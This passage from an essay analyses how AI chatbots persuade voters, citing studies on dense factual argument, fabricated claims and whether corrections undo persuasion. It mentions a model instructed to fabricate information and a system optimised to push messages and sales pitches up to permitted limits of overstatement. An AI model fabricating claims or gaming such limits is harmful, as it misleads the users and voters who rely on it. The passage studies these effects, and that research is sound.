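The developer could respond by blocking the 50 borderline messages as well. This would block some harmless messages, and the chatbot would still send the permitted messages closest to the new limit, but these would be nearer to clear persuasion than the old ones. Similarly, a regulator who lets insulation salesmen overstate savings by up to 10% should expect a system trained on sales to promise £110 to every customer who would really save £100. If that is too much, the regulator can set the limit at 5%. The exact limit matters little when people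 write the pitches, because most pitches will be well below it, but if a system searches for the best permitted pitch, the regulator should choose a limit that she would be content for every pitch to reach.

Another possibility is to have the chatbot choose the permitted message that best answers the user's question, which might make borderline messages rare again.

### The case for factual, dense argument

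Someone could reasonably see these results as very good news. Political persuasion often consists of slogans and attack advertisements, and by Vargiu and Nai's estimate, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots did much better by giving people polite, relevant arguments and answering their objections, which we would admire in a human teacher.

Many findings fit this view. Evidence worked better than stories or moral appeals, and appeals to fear and guilt seemed to backfire. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information in their 2025 experiments, it made more false claims but did not change significantly more minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. On this view, the false claims were a by-product of making so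 many claims, some of which would probably be wrong. Vargiu and Nai draw the "hopeful lesson" that "civility and facts still matter".

A chatbot that gives someone many relevant facts, which she recognises as reasons, also comes close to meeting Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for persuasion. Even if some of the claims are false, she may be reasoning well from what she has heard. Hackenburg and colleagues add that such a chatbot could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what they would otherwise have heard. For example, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would inform them better than a leaflet that is right half the time, but not better than a good newspaper.

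The less hopeful reading is that people respond to the *appearance* of evidence. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. A voter may reasonably think that anyone who knows so much about housing is probably right about it. But this makes her easy to exploit, because a language model can produce an impressive list for almost any conclusion. We cannot tell from Hackenburg and colleagues' data whether each claim added a little weight, whether a longer list was more likely to include the one argument a person cared about, or whether people took the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

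### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A direct test would keep the number of claims fixed and vary their relevance. One group could hear 12 strong arguments for building more houses, and another could hear four of those arguments plus eight true but irrelevant facts about bricks. If people are weighing reasons, the first group should change its views much more. If both groups changed their views equally, that would suggest that the number of claims accounted for most of the effect. Replacing the strong arguments with convincing lies would be less informative, since even a careful reasoner can be taken in by a lie she has no way to check.

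Researchers could also tell people afterwards what the AI had left out or got wrong. A change of mind should mostly survive this if it rested on good reasons, but not if it rested on a misleading selection of facts. Costello and colleagues did something similar with conspiracy theories. When they corrected the false claims that a model had made in favour of a theory, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In their fourth experiment, they also corrected the model's claims after it had argued against a theory, and its effect survived, even though the two kinds of argument had been about equally effective before the corrections. A useful next step would be to repeat the experiment with political arguments and to supply missing facts as well as corrections.

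Finally, researchers can test whether people learn to tell good advice from bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then let them discuss five of the questions with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whether to trust the AI. The reliable AI then convinced them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable AI convinced people 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

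These results fit the less hopeful reading better, since people who are good at weighing reasons should have noticed something wrong with four bad arguments in a row. But the questions were deliberately hard, and the participants responded to evidence about the AI's reliability when they had any. They would seldom get such evidence in politics. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on housing policy might wait ten years to see whether rents fall, and even then she wouldn't know what would have happened under the other policy.
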